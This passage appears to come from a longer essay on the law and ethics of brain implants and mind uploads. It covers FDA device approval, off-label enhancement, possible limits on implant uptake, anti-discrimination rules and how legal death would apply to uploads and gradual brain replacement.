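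When the FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, it compares the benefits and risks for the people who would use it. This test does not exclude enhancement. American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or functions of the body, even if it treats no disease. The FDA has approved breast implants, for example, for healthy women who want larger breasts. A company could likewise apply to sell a memory implant to healthy adults. It would need strong evidence of benefit to justify brain surgery, but it would not have to show that society would be better off if many people had the implant.

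Enhancement could also begin without any such application. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, doctors may generally use it for others, though the company may not advertise those uses. If the FDA approved an implant for people with ALS, a surgeon could give it to a healthy programmer who asked for it. Hospital rules, the price and fear of lawsuits would discourage this, especially at first. But it could happen without any regulator deciding that enhancing healthy people was acceptable.

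Each of these decisions could be sensible and the combined result still be one that almost nobody wanted. In the imagined town where five opponents merged each year to keep their jobs, each could have signed a valid consent form for a safe and effective device. Fishing authorities deal with a similar problem by limiting the total catch, because a thousand boats can each take a reasonable amount and together deplete the stock.

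A limit on the number of implants would be much harder to defend, because it would mean turning patients away. A government could instead track how many jobs require an implant and how people without one are faring, then act if refusing an implant put people at too great a disadvantage. A legislature would have to assign this task to an agency, because neither the FDA nor the ethics committees have it now.

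### How the law would classify hybrids and uploads

A person with an implant is a legal person like anyone else. No legal status ranks above that of a person, so even if Agar is right about post-persons, the first post-persons would each have one vote and the same legal protection from being killed as everyone else.

Existing rules already protect some kinds of altered people. UNESCO's genome declaration gives everyone a right to respect for their dignity whatever their genetic characteristics, and Article 11 of the Oviedo Convention bans discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage. A child whose parents had her genes edited illegally would therefore have the same protection as any other child. But these rules concern genes, so a man who lost a job because he had an implant, or because he refused one, would have to rely on some other law. A disabled patient could often use disability law,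 but a healthy person with an implant might not qualify.

Uploads would be in a far weaker position. They would have no genome to link them to the human family in the way the genome declaration describes, and the law treats computer programs as property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, although it is unclear whether a copy of a human mind would count as artificial intelligence. A sympathetic owner could set up a company to hold property and pay for an upload's computer, but the company's human directors would still control whether the computer stayed on.

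In most American states, a person is legally dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. If a man's brain were destroyed in scanning it to upload his mind, he would be legally dead and his property would go to his heirs, even if the upload had his memories.

Gradual replacement would be harder to classify. If devices had taken over everything a woman's brain used to do, a judge might be asked to declare her dead even though she could come to court and object. The judge would have to decide whether her brain was still functioning or the devices were functioning in its place. The statutes don't settle this, because legislators wrote them with patients on ventilators in mind.
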